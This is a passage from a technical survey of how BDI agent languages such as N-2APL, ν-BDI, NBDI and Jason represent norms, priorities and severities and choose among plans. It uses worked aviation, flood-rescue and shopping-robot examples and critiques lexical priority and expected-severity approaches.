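| Deal with a family emergency | 2 hours | 12:00 | 9:00–11:00 |
| Review a conference paper | 3 hours | 17:00 | 11:00–14:00, later moved to 13:00–16:00 |
| Review a first workshop paper | 2 hours | 14:00 | 11:00–13:00 |
| Review a second workshop paper | 2 hours | 17:00 | rejected |
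| Send the conference paper to a student for comments | minutes | none | rejected |

The first workshop review has an earlier deadline than the conference review, so the agent puts it first and moves the conference review back, which still leaves enough time. The second workshop review would end at 18:00, an hour late, so the agent drops it and accepts the sanction. It rejects the last plan because the conference forbids sharing papers, and the sanction for doing so has a higher priority than getting the comments.

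Alechina and colleagues call the resulting set of plans *preference-maximal*. The set is feasible, and each plan left out either could not meet its deadline even alone, clashes with accepted plans that are at least as important, or breaks a prohibition that is at least as important. They call an agent that commits to such a set "norm-aware rational" and prove that the procedure always finds one, in time that grows at most with the square of the number of plans. The definition lists only reasons for leaving plans out, so taken literally it would also approve of an agent that kept a plan that breaks a prohibition more important than the plan, although the procedure rejects such plans.

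The preference-maximal standard is less demanding than Ethan's rule when priorities are equal. Alechina and colleagues describe three equally important atomic plans, A, B and C. A conflicts with both B and C, but B and C are compatible. The best choice is B and C together, but A alone is also preference-maximal. If each plan meets an obligation, an agent that considers A first will meet one obligation and violate two equally serious ones. Ethan's rule would not allow this, because it counts violations of the same rank.

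### The argument from tractability

Alechina and colleagues accept the weaker standard because the best set of plans is hard to find. They show that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case as the number of plans grows. When all the plans have the same deadline, the task can become the knapsack problem of choosing items of different sizes and values to fit the most value into a bag. They also use this result to defend ranking itself, because an agent that could trade several small sanctions against a large one would have to search combinations of plans, which would make its deliberation intractable.

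This argument about computing time gives a designer a reason not to make the agent add up sanctions, but it doesn't show that small sanctions never add up to more than a large one. It is also weak for an agent with few plans. Twelve plans have only 4,096 combinations, and a computer can check them all in a moment.

The knapsack comparison also assumes that each plan has a numerical value. If atomic plans are only ranked and share one deadline, an agent can easily find the best set by Ethan's kind of counting. The agent takes the shortest plans of the highest priority first, then the shortest of the next, and so on until the time runs out. If the three equally important plans had the same deadline, the first would have to be the longest, so this method would choose the other two. N-2APL therefore sacrifices more than necessary, at least in this special case.

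Some of the language's restrictions exist to keep scheduling tractable. For example, N-2APL prohibitions never expire. A prohibition that lapsed at 18:00 would in effect give some plans an earliest starting time, and Alechina and colleagues prove that scheduling becomes intractable if prohibitions have deadlines. A plan must also be either wholly atomic or not atomic at all.

Some choices remain hard even when violations are ranked. Grandi and colleagues prove that an agent can quickly compare two given plans under their rule, but that finding out whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Their agent has to assemble plans from single actions, whereas Ethan and N-2APL avoid most of this work because an outside planner or a programmer supplies the plans.

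### Many lesser violations against one greater

Philosophers call the idea behind these rules lexical priority. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the standard example of a choice between killing an innocent person and giving any number of people mild headaches. Many people think that avoiding the headaches could not justify the killing, no matter how many people would have them, though some philosophers disagree.

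The example is persuasive because a death is so much worse than a headache, but Ethan applies the same principle to every pair of neighbouring ranks. In the brake-failure scenario, hitting airport hardware ranks as worse than damaging the agent's own aircraft, so an agent forced to choose would wreck its aircraft rather than break one runway light. The designer could give the two concerns the same rank, but then one violation of either would count exactly as much as one of the other. To rank breaking a light as worse than a scratch but less bad than a wreck, the designer would have to split damage to the aircraft into separate concerns.

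N-2APL has the same problem. Suppose an agent has five hours left, enough for either one long conference review or five one-hour workshop reviews. If the conference has even slightly higher priority, the agent reviews for the conference and ends up on five blacklists. Alechina and colleagues say that sanctions are not necessarily commensurable. We may be unable to say, for example, whether being late for a major conference is as bad as being late for two workshops. That is plausible, but it doesn't support a rule that always favours the conference. If nobody can say how the two compare, the agent has no more reason to favour the conference than the workshops.

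Prohibitions make matters worse because the agent compares a plan's priority only with that of the gravest prohibition it breaks. A plan that breaks ten prohibitions passes as long as each is even slightly less important than the goal. The agent also tests each plan separately, so the test doesn't lead it to prefer a plan that achieves the same goal without breaking any prohibitions.

Drechsler and Plump add "hard" rules, which take precedence over all ordinary priorities. Their program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule whenever some other action breaks none. In a list they offer only as an illustration, non-discrimination is hard and protecting life is not, although life has the highest ordinary priority. The program would therefore endanger someone's life rather than use a discriminatory criterion to protect it. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a total order may be too rigid,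 and suggest partial orders, thresholds or context-dependent priorities as possible remedies.

### One person or a hundred

Ethan's rule also doesn't account for how many people a plan puts at risk. If the aircraft could land in a field with one person or a field with a hundred, both plans would risk colliding with people (5) and break the 500-foot rule (2), so they would rank as equally ethical. Presumably the agent would then follow the order of the plans in its program, as Gwendolen does, and might choose the crowded field just because the planner listed it first.

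A designer could replace "do not collide with people" with a separate concern for each person at risk. The rule counts violations of the same rank, so hitting a hundred people would then be worse than hitting one. This is probably the best repair available within Ethan, but it works only if the planner can detect how many people are in each field. It also makes the result depend on how the designer divides other concerns. Splitting the 500-foot rule into two rules of the same rank would make low flying count double, although the flight would be no more dangerous.

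Another option is to add a more serious concern about colliding with a crowd, but this creates an arbitrary cut-off, as dividing speeds into bands does. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has similar difficulty with values that an agent can satisfy to different degrees.

### Small risks of the gravest violation

Ethan's planner labels a plan with every concern that it *risks* violating but gives no probabilities, so someone has to decide how large a risk must be to be labelled. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that all three natural answers have problems.

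If any risk at all counts, almost every plan gets the gravest label, because nearly every flight has some chance of hurting someone. The plans then tie at the top rank, and trivial concerns decide between them. Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three medicines for a fatal disease. All three would cure the patient, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the third. Under Ethan's rule, all three would get the label "risks killing the patient". If the third medicine also caused a headache and the first did not, a doctor following the rule would choose the first over the third, even though the first is far more likely to kill the patient.

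If a plan is labelled as violating a norm only when the violation is certain, the most serious ethical concerns will almost never affect the choice of plan, because hardly anything is certain. A plan that gave an aircraft a 0.99 probability of hitting someone would not be labelled as a violation.

The remaining answer is to set a threshold, so that the planner attaches the label only when the risk is above, say, 1%. Suppose each low pass over a village has a 0.8% chance of hurting someone. A plan with two passes would get the label, because their combined risk is about 1.6%, but a single pass would not. If the agent chooses one pass at a time, no pass is ever labelled, and after a hundred passes the chance that it has hurt someone is about 55%. Huemer objects that such a rule permits each of two acts, whether or not the agent performs the other, yet forbids performing both.

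Chad Lee-Stronach defends lexical priority in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), arguing that theories with such priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Smith builds on this work and uses the idea of a *de minimis* risk, one so small that an agent may ignore it. This is again a kind of threshold, and Smith acknowledges that it could undermine the whole framework if handled badly. Smith therefore proposes measuring the relevant risk by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable. A designer who used this measure for an aircraft would need an account of which accidents are abnormal.

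Research on machine ethics has since moved towards using the probabilities themselves. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), by Simon Kolker and others, observes that the typical approach often does not account for probability or uncertainty. Their method is to imagine each possible outcome of an action and ask whether the decision would look justified in hindsight. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) explains that one way to criticise an action under this method is to show that it was more likely than an alternative to violate the moral theory. That criticism would rule out the doctor's first two medicines and leave the third. Dennis lists how risk and uncertainty interact with all these approaches as a question still to explore.

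### Concerns that nobody has ranked against each other

Ethan assumes that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that its designer has foreseen them all. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that this makes the approach unsuitable for unconstrained, changing environments. Nallur also says, wrongly, that the approach assumes only one possible plan; Ethan compares several. Dennis and colleagues themselves raise the problem of overlapping contexts. If one context ranks concern A above B, and another ranks concern C above B, the agent has no information about how A compares with C.

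The danger is that an agent that stores ranks as numbers will compare them anyway. The aviation scenarios provide an example. In the intruder scenario, colliding with an aircraft has rank 4. In the low-fuel scenario, damaging critical infrastructure also has rank 4. Now suppose that the aircraft runs low on fuel while an intruder is approaching, and the agent pools the two lists:

| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
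|---|---|---|
| Return to base | colliding with an aircraft | 4 |
| Land on an empty public road | damaging infrastructure, flying below 500 feet | 4, 2 |

The plans tie at rank 4, so the 500-foot rule determines the choice. The agent would therefore risk a mid-air collision to avoid landing on an empty road. The two dangers share a rank only because each happened to have the same number of steps below it on its designer's list, not because anyone judged them equally grave.

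Dennis and colleagues recognise that their plan order would need extending to handle missing comparisons and conflicts, and leave this to future work. For contexts that the designer did not foresee, they propose giving the surroundings their own agent. The aircraft would send this agent its general concerns, such as not harming people, and learn which outcomes would violate them there. This would help the aircraft recognise violations in an unfamiliar place, but the aircraft would still need a ranking that covered all of them.

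Drechsler and Plump's program reports a tie when its priorities can't separate two actions, instead of choosing one arbitrarily. A person can then decide, or the designer can add a principle. This approach would also work for concerns that nobody has compared, if the program marks them as unranked instead of giving them equal numbers. But an aircraft with no brakes can't wait for a person to decide, so its designer would also have to choose a default in advance.

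## Weighing violations against goals with numbers

An agent needs more than a ranking to decide whether an aircraft should accept near-certain damage to runway lights to avoid a slight chance of hitting someone. It needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much worse one is than the other. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) lists as an open problem how far an agent's ethical considerations need labels for severity and uncertainty. If a designer supplies both as numbers, the obvious way to combine them is to multiply them.

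### Expected severity

The expected severity of a plan is a sum over the norms that it may breach. For each norm, the agent multiplies the probability that the norm applies and the plan breaches it by the severity of the breach. The plan's net value is the value of its goal minus this sum:

```
expected severity(p)  =  sum over norms n of
                         P(n applies and p breaches n) × severity(n)

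net value(p)          =  value of the goal − expected severity(p)
```

If the plan may fail, the agent should first multiply the goal's value by the chance of success.

The commuter's chance of breaking the ticket norm was 0.36, so if fare dodging has a severity of 10, the trip has an expected severity of 3.6. An errand worth 5 has a net value of 1.4, so the commuter goes. An errand worth 3 has a net value of −0.6, so the commuter stays at home, provided staying at home breaks no norm and is worth 0.

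The violations don't have to be independent. If a plan could damage the aircraft and the runway lights in the same accident, the two terms can still be added, as long as the severities can be. The sum also avoids the problem that thresholds had with repeated low passes over a village. If each pass has a 0.8% chance of hurting someone and the severity is 1,000, each pass adds 8, whether the agent considers the passes one at a time or all together.

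To calculate net value, the designer has to put goals and violations on one scale, which means deciding how many errands are worth one dodged fare. Comparing plans for the same goal doesn't require this, because multiplying every severity by ten doesn't change which plan is best. But it would stop the agent from running the errand worth 5, whose net value would fall to −31.

### The runway calculation

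The aircraft whose brakes fail before take-off turns left under Ethan's lexicographic rule. Dennis and colleagues give no probabilities for its three routes, so the ones below are invented. The table shows each route's expected severity under two sets of severities, listed in the order own damage, airport hardware, people, manned aircraft. Both sets rank the four outcomes the same way.

| Route | Chance of each outcome | With 1, 2, 3, 4 | With 1, 10, 1,000, 10,000 |
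|---|---|---|---|
| Left | own damage 0.9, hardware 0.8 | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 | 0.9 + 8 = 8.9 |
| Right | own damage 0.9, people 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 300 = 300.9 |
| Straight on | manned aircraft 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,000 |

With the first set, the aircraft continues straight towards the manned aircraft; with the second, it turns left, and the order of the three routes reverses. The value of the goal does not affect the choice, because it is the same for every route.

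A designer who reuses ranks as severities gets the first result, but rough judgements that few people would hesitate over are enough to avoid it. Left and right carry the same risk of damage to the agent's own aircraft, so those terms cancel. Left is then better than right if 0.3 times the severity of hitting a person exceeds 0.8 times that of hitting hardware, which means hitting a person must be more than about 2.7 times as bad as hitting a runway light. If hitting hardware is twice as bad as damaging the agent's own aircraft, left also beats straight on when hitting a manned aircraft is more than 25 times as bad as that damage.

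The probabilities matter as much as the severities. With the second set, going straight on becomes the best route if the chance of a collision falls below 0.00089, or about 1 in 1,100. Under Ethan's rule, the agent would still turn left, as long as the planner labelled the risk at all. Using expected severity, the doctor with three medicines also chooses the safest one, even if it causes a headache.

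An agent without trustworthy probabilities can compare worst cases instead. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) describes an agent deciding whether to move right. If it doesn't move right, it will certainly violate a norm, with a severity of 1. If it does, it will violate a norm with a severity of 2 if a particular condition holds, and it doesn't know whether the condition holds. The agent doesn't move right, because the worst case is then 1 rather than 2. An agent that minimised expected severity would move right whenever it thought the condition was less than 50% likely.

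On the runway, the worst-case rule selects a left turn with both sets of severities, but other numbers can change the result even if the ranking stays the same. With severities of 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.8, the worst case is 3 for turning left and 2.8 for going straight on, so the rule selects straight on. The rule also treats a one-in-a-billion collision exactly like a certain one.

### Utility and violation in ν-BDI

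ν-BDI (pronounced "new BDI") puts goals and violations into one sum, though without probabilities. Its examples come from flood response, where an agent helps a human team to isolate a flooded area and evacuate the people in it.

Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012), in *Nu-BDI*, begin with a finer version of plan suppression. Instead of removing a whole plan that might break a norm, their agent goes through the plan's steps and attaches conditions to them. Suppose area 2 is flooded and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another obliges the agent to reroute traffic through an area numbered one to three higher than the flooded one. The annotated plan is then:

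```
isolate(2)
evacuate(2, Y)     where Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6
reroute(2, Z)      where 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5
```

The agent copies an obligation's conditions onto the step and adds the reverse of a prohibition's conditions. It can still evacuate people to area 4 or 5, whereas with suppression it would have lost the plan.

The rule for reversing conditions has a flaw as printed, because it reverses each condition separately and requires all the reversed conditions to hold. A ban on evacuating into areas 3 to 5 has two conditions, Y ≥ 3 and Y ≤ 5. Reversing them gives Y < 3 and Y > 5, but no area satisfies both, so the agent would find every evacuation forbidden. The rule should join the reversed conditions with "or".

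The annotation also constrains only the steps that a plan contains. The rerouting norm adds no condition to a plan with no rerouting step, so that plan passes even though it does nothing about the obligation. Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the first compliant plan overlooks others that would fulfil more obligations. They have the agent rank plans by utility instead of only checking compliance, mainly because some goals are impossible to achieve without a violation.

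*BDI reasoning with normative considerations*, a longer article on the same architecture, gives the formula:

```
utility  =  base utility
            + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight)
            − (norms violated × violation weight)
```

Base utility is what achieving the goal is worth. To count violations and fulfilments, the agent simulates the plan:

1. It copies its beliefs and sets aside any violations already on record.
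2. It applies the effects of the plan's first action to the copy.
3. It activates norms whose conditions now hold, removes those that have expired, and records which norms the action has violated or fulfilled.
4. It does the same for each remaining action, then counts the results.

This gives the agent the look-ahead that BDI platforms usually lack, and the article's example shows why it matters. Area 1 is flooded, and isolating it makes area 2 unsafe. Only then does the prohibition on evacuating people into area 2 come into force, so a check made before the plan started would have missed it. A second norm obliges the agent to send emergency services from an area numbered 2 to 4. The agent has six versions of its plan, all with a base utility of 0, and both weights are 1:

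| Evacuate to | Send services from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent chooses the fourth version. If area 4 had no emergency services to send, three of the remaining versions would tie at 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer sending ambulances from slightly too far away over moving people into an unsafe area. The formula uses one violation weight for all norms, so it measures how many norms a plan breaks but not how serious the violations are. Giving each norm its own severity would solve this. If the prohibition had a severity of 10 and the obligation 1, and fulfilment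 counted for nothing, evacuating people into area 2 would carry a penalty of at least 10, while sending the distant ambulances would carry a penalty of only 1.

Awarding points for fulfilling norms causes a different problem. The winning plan makes area 2 unsafe and later makes it safe again, and it gains a point for respecting a prohibition that its own first step activated. A plan could offset a real violation by activating a harmless norm and then complying with it. Setting the fulfilment weight to zero removes this loophole.

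If the designer sets both base utility and the fulfilment weight to zero, a plan's utility is negative exactly when the simulation finds a violation. The agent can then comply fully, as far as it can foresee, by discarding those plans. The article also suggests a less strict version that caps the number of violations. A designer could raise the cap one violation at a time until some plan qualified, so that the agent broke two norms only when no plan broke fewer. A cap has the same weakness as the single weight.

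A ν-BDI agent assumes that its actions always succeed, so every probability in its expected severity is 0 or 1. Meneguzzi and his co-authors leave adding a probabilistic model for future work. They criticise n-BDI's many degrees partly because their combined effect may be unpredictable. That criticism is fair, but the runway calculation shows that a plain sum can also give surprising results.

### Choosing norms by their benefits

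ν-BDI assesses plans. NBDI, by Neto, da Silva and de Lucena (2011), in *NBDI*, first decides which norms to obey, by asking how each one affects the agent's own desires. Its scenario is a rescue of aid workers from a dangerous place, under a commander who controls the troops and helicopters. Three norms are in force:

- The agent must evacuate the workers. The commander rewards it with more troops and land-based helicopters if it does, and takes back some troops if it doesn't.
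- It must not evacuate them in bad weather, or it loses some of its helicopters.
- It must not use helicopters in bad weather. The rewards are more troops or helicopters, and the punishment is to return some troops.

The agent adds up what it gains and loses by fulfilling each norm, does the same for violating it, and fulfils the norm unless violation scores higher. Neto and colleagues let every element count as 1:

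| Norm | Fulfil | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the workers | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | −1 |
| No evacuation in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| No helicopters in bad weather | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | −1 |

The agent initially intends to fulfil all three, but the first two conflict when the weather is bad. It resolves the conflict by comparing totals. Evacuating and breaking the weather ban gives 3 − 2 = 1, and staying put gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent evacuates. The norms it intends to fulfil then change the priorities of its desires and plans by 1 each. The evacuation moves up and plans that use helicopters move down, so the agent attempts the rescue without helicopters.

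These scores don't match Neto and colleagues' published algorithm. In that algorithm, a punishment that obliges the agent to do something can only raise the score for violation or leave it unchanged, so giving up troops or helicopters should count as 0, not −1 or −2. The weather ban would then score −1 if fulfilled and 0 if violated, and the agent would decide to break it before any conflict arose. The agent would still end up doing the same thing in this case, though not in every case.

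In NBDI, a norm's contribution combines the sanction with the loss to the agent's own goals, and leaves out how morally serious a violation is. The weather ban presumably exists to keep crews and passengers alive, but the calculation includes only the desire it obstructs and the equipment the agent would lose by breaking it. Neto and colleagues intend this, since they want agents whose main purpose is to achieve their desires. The method therefore suits norms that are mostly about incentives, such as the terms of a contract, much better than norms that protect people.

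### An ethical governor in Jason

An ethical governor is a separate component that vets or chooses actions on ethical grounds. Dennis and Fisher trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed a governor for autonomous weapons that vetoed any attack that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. If an attack passed, the governor searched for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. Later "consequence engines" at the Bristol Robotics Lab simulated what would happen to nearby people and robots after each possible action, then scored the actions with a weighted sum.

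Simulation works for predicting collisions but not for judging a threat to someone's privacy or freedom. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose several "evidential reasoners", each specialised in one ethical consideration, and an "arbiter" that decides between them. Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, build this design in Jason. Each part is a BDI agent of its own, and a decision goes as follows:

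1. The execution agent, which will carry out the action, asks every evidential reasoner for a suggestion.
2. Each reasoner proposes one action and gives it a utility, from 1 to 3 in their main example.
3. The arbiter multiplies each utility by a number that the programmer has assigned to that reasoner.
4. It sends the action with the highest result back to the execution agent.

The communication code is the same for every application, so a programmer only has to write the reasoners' rules, the multipliers and the actions. That makes it easy to experiment with different weights.

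The arbiter doesn't add up utilities from different reasoners. If two reasoners each propose stopping with utility 2, and a third proposes driving on with utility 3, the robot drives on. Each reasoner also scores only its own suggestion, so the safety reasoner can signal that another proposal is dangerous only by giving its own a high score. The governor therefore selects the suggestion with the highest individual score, which may not be the action with the lowest expected severity.

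#### The radiation experiment

The main test takes place on a simulated grid where a person walks between inspection points and a robot tries to keep them out of radiation. Cells have low (yellow), medium (orange) or high (red) radiation. The robot has two reasoners:

| Situation | Safety proposes | Autonomy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Person in danger, robot far away | move closer: 3 for red, 2 for orange, 1 for yellow | stay put: 1, or 3 if the person is annoyed |
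| Person in danger, robot close | warn: 3, 2 or 1 | move away: 1, or 3 if annoyed |
| No danger, robot close | stay put: 1 | move away: 2, or 3 if annoyed |

The person counts as annoyed once the robot has been close for at least four steps in a row. Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps with each of four pairs of multipliers:

| Multipliers (safety, autonomy) | Warnings | Red cells entered | Orange | Yellow | Longest annoyance (steps) | Safety's choices | Autonomy's choices |
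|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1 | 79 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 166 | 34 |
| 3, 1.5 | 77 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 168 | 32 |
| 1, 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 13 | 187 |
| 1, 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 200 |

Giving autonomy more weight made the person less annoyed but exposed them to more radiation. Giving safety more weight than in the first row did not protect them further. Cardoso and colleagues explain that warnings already had high utilities, so raising them changed nothing.

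The utilities also explain most of the other differences. In the first row, warning someone about an orange cell scores 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 for leaving an annoyed person alone. In the second row, the warning scores 6 and leaving the person alone scores 4.5, so the robot stays close for longer, which probably accounts for the ten steps of annoyance.

In the third row, safety's highest possible score is 3 × 1 = 3 and autonomy's lowest is 1 × 3 = 3, so safety can tie but never win outright. The arbiter replaces its current choice only when a new suggestion scores higher. Safety must therefore have got its 13 choices, presumably all warnings, because the program happened to process its suggestion first. Raising autonomy's multiplier from 3 to 3.5 breaks the ties and stops the warnings about red cells altogether, a larger effect than a designer might expect from the multipliers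 alone.

Cardoso and colleagues present the results as a way for developers to tune their weights, and the table serves that purpose. But it reports one run per setting on one map, so it can't show how often a person would enter a red cell under any given setting.

#### Yes, no or maybe

The arbiter can also work without utilities. In a second case study, a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Each of four reasoners labels its one possible action "yes", "no" or "maybe". The arbiter forwards every action marked "yes". If there are none, it picks the "maybe" from the highest-ranked reasoner, with safety first, then law, privacy and reliability. If every action is marked "no", the house does nothing.

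In the example run, the house has no beliefs about tobacco law, earlier incidents or whether the parents are at home:

| Reasoner | Action | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | warn the teenager | yes |
| Safety | warn the parents | no |
| Legal | warn the authorities | no |
| Reliability | log the activity | maybe |

The house warns the teenager, which seems sensible. But two of the "no" answers depend on the closed-world assumption, because the house can't prove that under-age smoking is illegal and so treats it as legal.

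The ranking applies only to the "maybe" answers. If safety and reliability both returned "yes", the arbiter would pass both actions to the execution agent, which would take whichever came first in the list. A reasoner's "no" rejects only its own action. In Arkin's design the governor could veto an attack that another component had proposed, but here the privacy reasoner can't block the legal reasoner's call to the police.

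### Weights within priorities

A designer can imitate strict priorities with weights, but has to choose the weights for that purpose, as *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* points out. If every outcome is certain and no plan breaks more than nine norms of the same rank, severities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 give the same choices as Ethan's rule. The number of violations at each rank becomes a digit, and comparing totals means comparing digits from the left. With ten violations at a lower rank, the method can fail, because together they weigh as much as one violation at the next rank up.

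In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) give each rule both a priority and a weight. The agent first minimises the weighted sum of violations at the highest priority. It considers each lower level only to choose between plans that tie on every level above. The agent can use weights to trade off violations within a level, but no reduction in violations at a lower level justifies a violation at a higher one.

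Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one of them, but nothing physically stops it from walking out with both. The rule against leaving with unpaid goods has priority 1, and the rule to bring home everything has priority 0. The robot counts violations per object:

| What the robot does | Items stolen (priority 1) | Items missing (priority 0) |
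|---|---|---|
| Buys one item and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both | 2 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys one item. If both rules had the same priority and the same weight, buying one item would tie with buying one and stealing the other, and a slightly higher weight on pleasing the customer would make the robot steal. Giving the goal of pleasing the customer a lower priority prevents this whatever the weights are.

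The robot can also explain its decisions in these terms. When asked why it didn't bring everything, it answers that it could have done so only by breaking a more important rule. Kasenberg and colleagues showed such dialogues to 89 people, who found them easier to understand than two cruder kinds of explanation and reported a better grasp of how the robot decides. The study compared ways of explaining a decision, so it isn't evidence that people prefer the mixed rule itself.

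For the runway, a designer could put people and manned aircraft on the upper level, and the agent's own aircraft and the lights on the lower one. The aircraft would still never sacrifice a life to save equipment. But if a wreck had a larger weight than a damaged light, the aircraft could now damage one light to avoid being wrecked, while still giving the light some weight.

Priority levels work less well when outcomes are uncertain. The shopping robot knows exactly what each action will do, so its plans often tie at the upper level. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) covers actions with uncertain outcomes. It describes agents that obey as many important norms as possible at the lowest violation cost, and tests the approach on a simulated vacuum cleaner. If an agent calculates expected costs at each priority level, however, two plans will rarely have exactly the same risk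 of hurting someone, so the upper level decides almost everything. The aircraft would then wreck itself and every light on the runway to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a billion. A designer can prevent this by treating risks within a set margin of each other as tied, much as the tolerant self-driving taxi did with violations, but must then justify the size of the margin as well.

### Wrongs that should have no price

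With the second set of runway severities, hitting a person has a severity of 1,000 and breaking a light has a severity of 10, so the agent would hit someone to save 101 lights. Raising the first severity to a million, or to any other finite number, would only raise the number of lights needed. Many people would say that no number of lights justifies hitting a person, and that an agent that looks for such a number has misunderstood why hitting people is wrong.

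Making the severity infinite doesn't help, because any chance of an infinitely bad outcome, however small, has infinite expected severity. A medicine that kills one patient in five would then be no worse than one that kills one in a hundred million.

Dennis and Fisher object, more practically, that even if the point of ethics is to maximise human well-being, well-being is not easy to capture in a function, so designers end up balancing separate considerations such as safety and privacy. They add that techniques for optimising several objectives at once tend to make decisions harder to understand and verify. This is a good reason to keep the considerations separate for as long as possible, though the agent still has to choose in the end.

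One reply to the moral objection is that anyone who acts under risk puts a number on the possible harm, whether or not they write it down. Suppose an operator lets an aircraft fly when the flight is worth 100 and has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. The operator is behaving as if a death had a severity of at most a billion. Refusing to state the figure makes the decision harder to check without making the flight any safer.

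That argument justifies using numbers for small risks, but it doesn't cover the original case. Someone can consistently accept a tiny risk of death for a useful flight and still refuse to kill a person deliberately for ten billion times the benefit. Expected severity can't represent this view, because under it a certain death is exactly ten million times as bad as a one-in-ten-million chance of death.

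A second reply is to use numbers only to choose among plans that satisfy a constraint. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tests this with simulated rescuers who each have an assigned victim but may come across others, and whose norm is to stay out of hazardous areas. An agent that only maximised utility broke the norm most often, because it entered hazardous areas to make extra rescues. The three kinds of agent with a constraint never broke the norm. One of them otherwise maximised utility, and it completed relatively few of its assigned rescues because it would abandon its own victim when others offered more utility.

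The constraint didn't always reduce task completion. A purely rule-following agent completed 81.3% of its assigned tasks, compared with 72.6% for an agent that considered only the task. But these runs included a penalty for crossing hazards, so avoiding them was probably useful as well as required. The effect of a constraint would be clearer in an environment where the forbidden route was also the fastest.

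*PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated people whose decisions come from prompts to a language model, scores the benefit of a violation separately from its legitimacy. A pedestrian at a red light may gain a lot by crossing, but the prompt for scoring that benefit includes the warning that it "does not by itself license violation". In the examples for the separate legitimacy prompt, being late scores only 12 and a fire some distance away only 18. Crossing to escape a nearby fire is much easier to justify, because no lawful route leads to safety in time and the pedestrian does no more than is needed to escape. Unlike subtraction, this method doesn't let a larger benefit make up for having had a lawful alternative. A language model still assigns the legitimacy score, so a designer would need to check those judgements as carefully as any severity value.

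Numbers can still be useful to an agent that has constraints and tests of legitimacy. If every route from the runway risked hitting someone, a constraint against that risk would rule them all out, but the aircraft would still have to take one. It could then compare a 30% chance of hitting one person with a 1% chance of hitting another. The objection has little force here, because the agent is using numbers to make a violation less likely, not to justify committing one to achieve a goal.

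## Writing norms, severities and plan choice in Jason

Jason has no special type for norms, severities or probabilities, so a programmer has to store them as ordinary beliefs and write the code that uses them. Take the commuter who gave a 0.9 chance that the ticket norm was in force and a 0.8 chance that it was peak time. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.72 that the norm applies to her. If fare dodging has a severity of 10, her agent could hold the norm in either of these forms:

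```
norm(ticket, 10, 0.72).                       // as arguments
norm(ticket)[severity(10), applies(0.72)].    // as annotations
```

In the first form, the numbers are arguments of the predicate `norm`, distinguished only by their position. In the second, they are annotations, labelled notes attached to a belief. According to Jason's documentation, annotations add no expressive power to the language but make programs much easier to read.

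### What the interpreter does with the numbers

The interpreter stores both forms and adds a `source` annotation, which records whether the belief came from perception, another agent or the agent itself. It gives no other annotation special treatment, so it handles `severity(10)` the same way it would handle `colour(blue)`.

When a plan or rule asks about a norm, the interpreter looks for a stored belief that matches. An annotated belief matches if it has at least the annotations that the query lists. Capital letters are variables, which the match fills in:

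| Query | Result for the annotated norm |
|---|---|
| `norm(ticket)` | succeeds |
| `norm(ticket)[severity(S)]` | succeeds, with S = 10 |
| `norm(ticket)[severity(8)]` | fails |
| `norm(ticket)[severity(S), deadline(D)]` | fails, because the norm has no deadline |

A query on the first form must have three arguments, so a programmer who later adds a deadline as a fourth must edit every plan that mentions the norm. Plans written for the annotated form would still work.

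Matching retrieves the numbers but doesn't calculate with them. The programmer has to supply a rule for that:

```
expected(N, E) :- norm(N)[severity(S), applies(P)] & E = S * P.
```

This gives an expected severity of 7.2 for a plan that is certain to breach the ticket norm if the norm applies. The programmer must also make plan selection depend on this value, for example by adding `expected(ticket, E) & E < 5` to the context condition of a plan for riding without a ticket.

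Plans can have annotations too. In *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason*, Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge (2007) annotate a plan with a chance of success of 0.3 and a usual payoff of 0.9. Jason takes the first applicable plan by default, so these numbers have no effect unless the programmer replaces the selection function with one, written in Java, that reads them.

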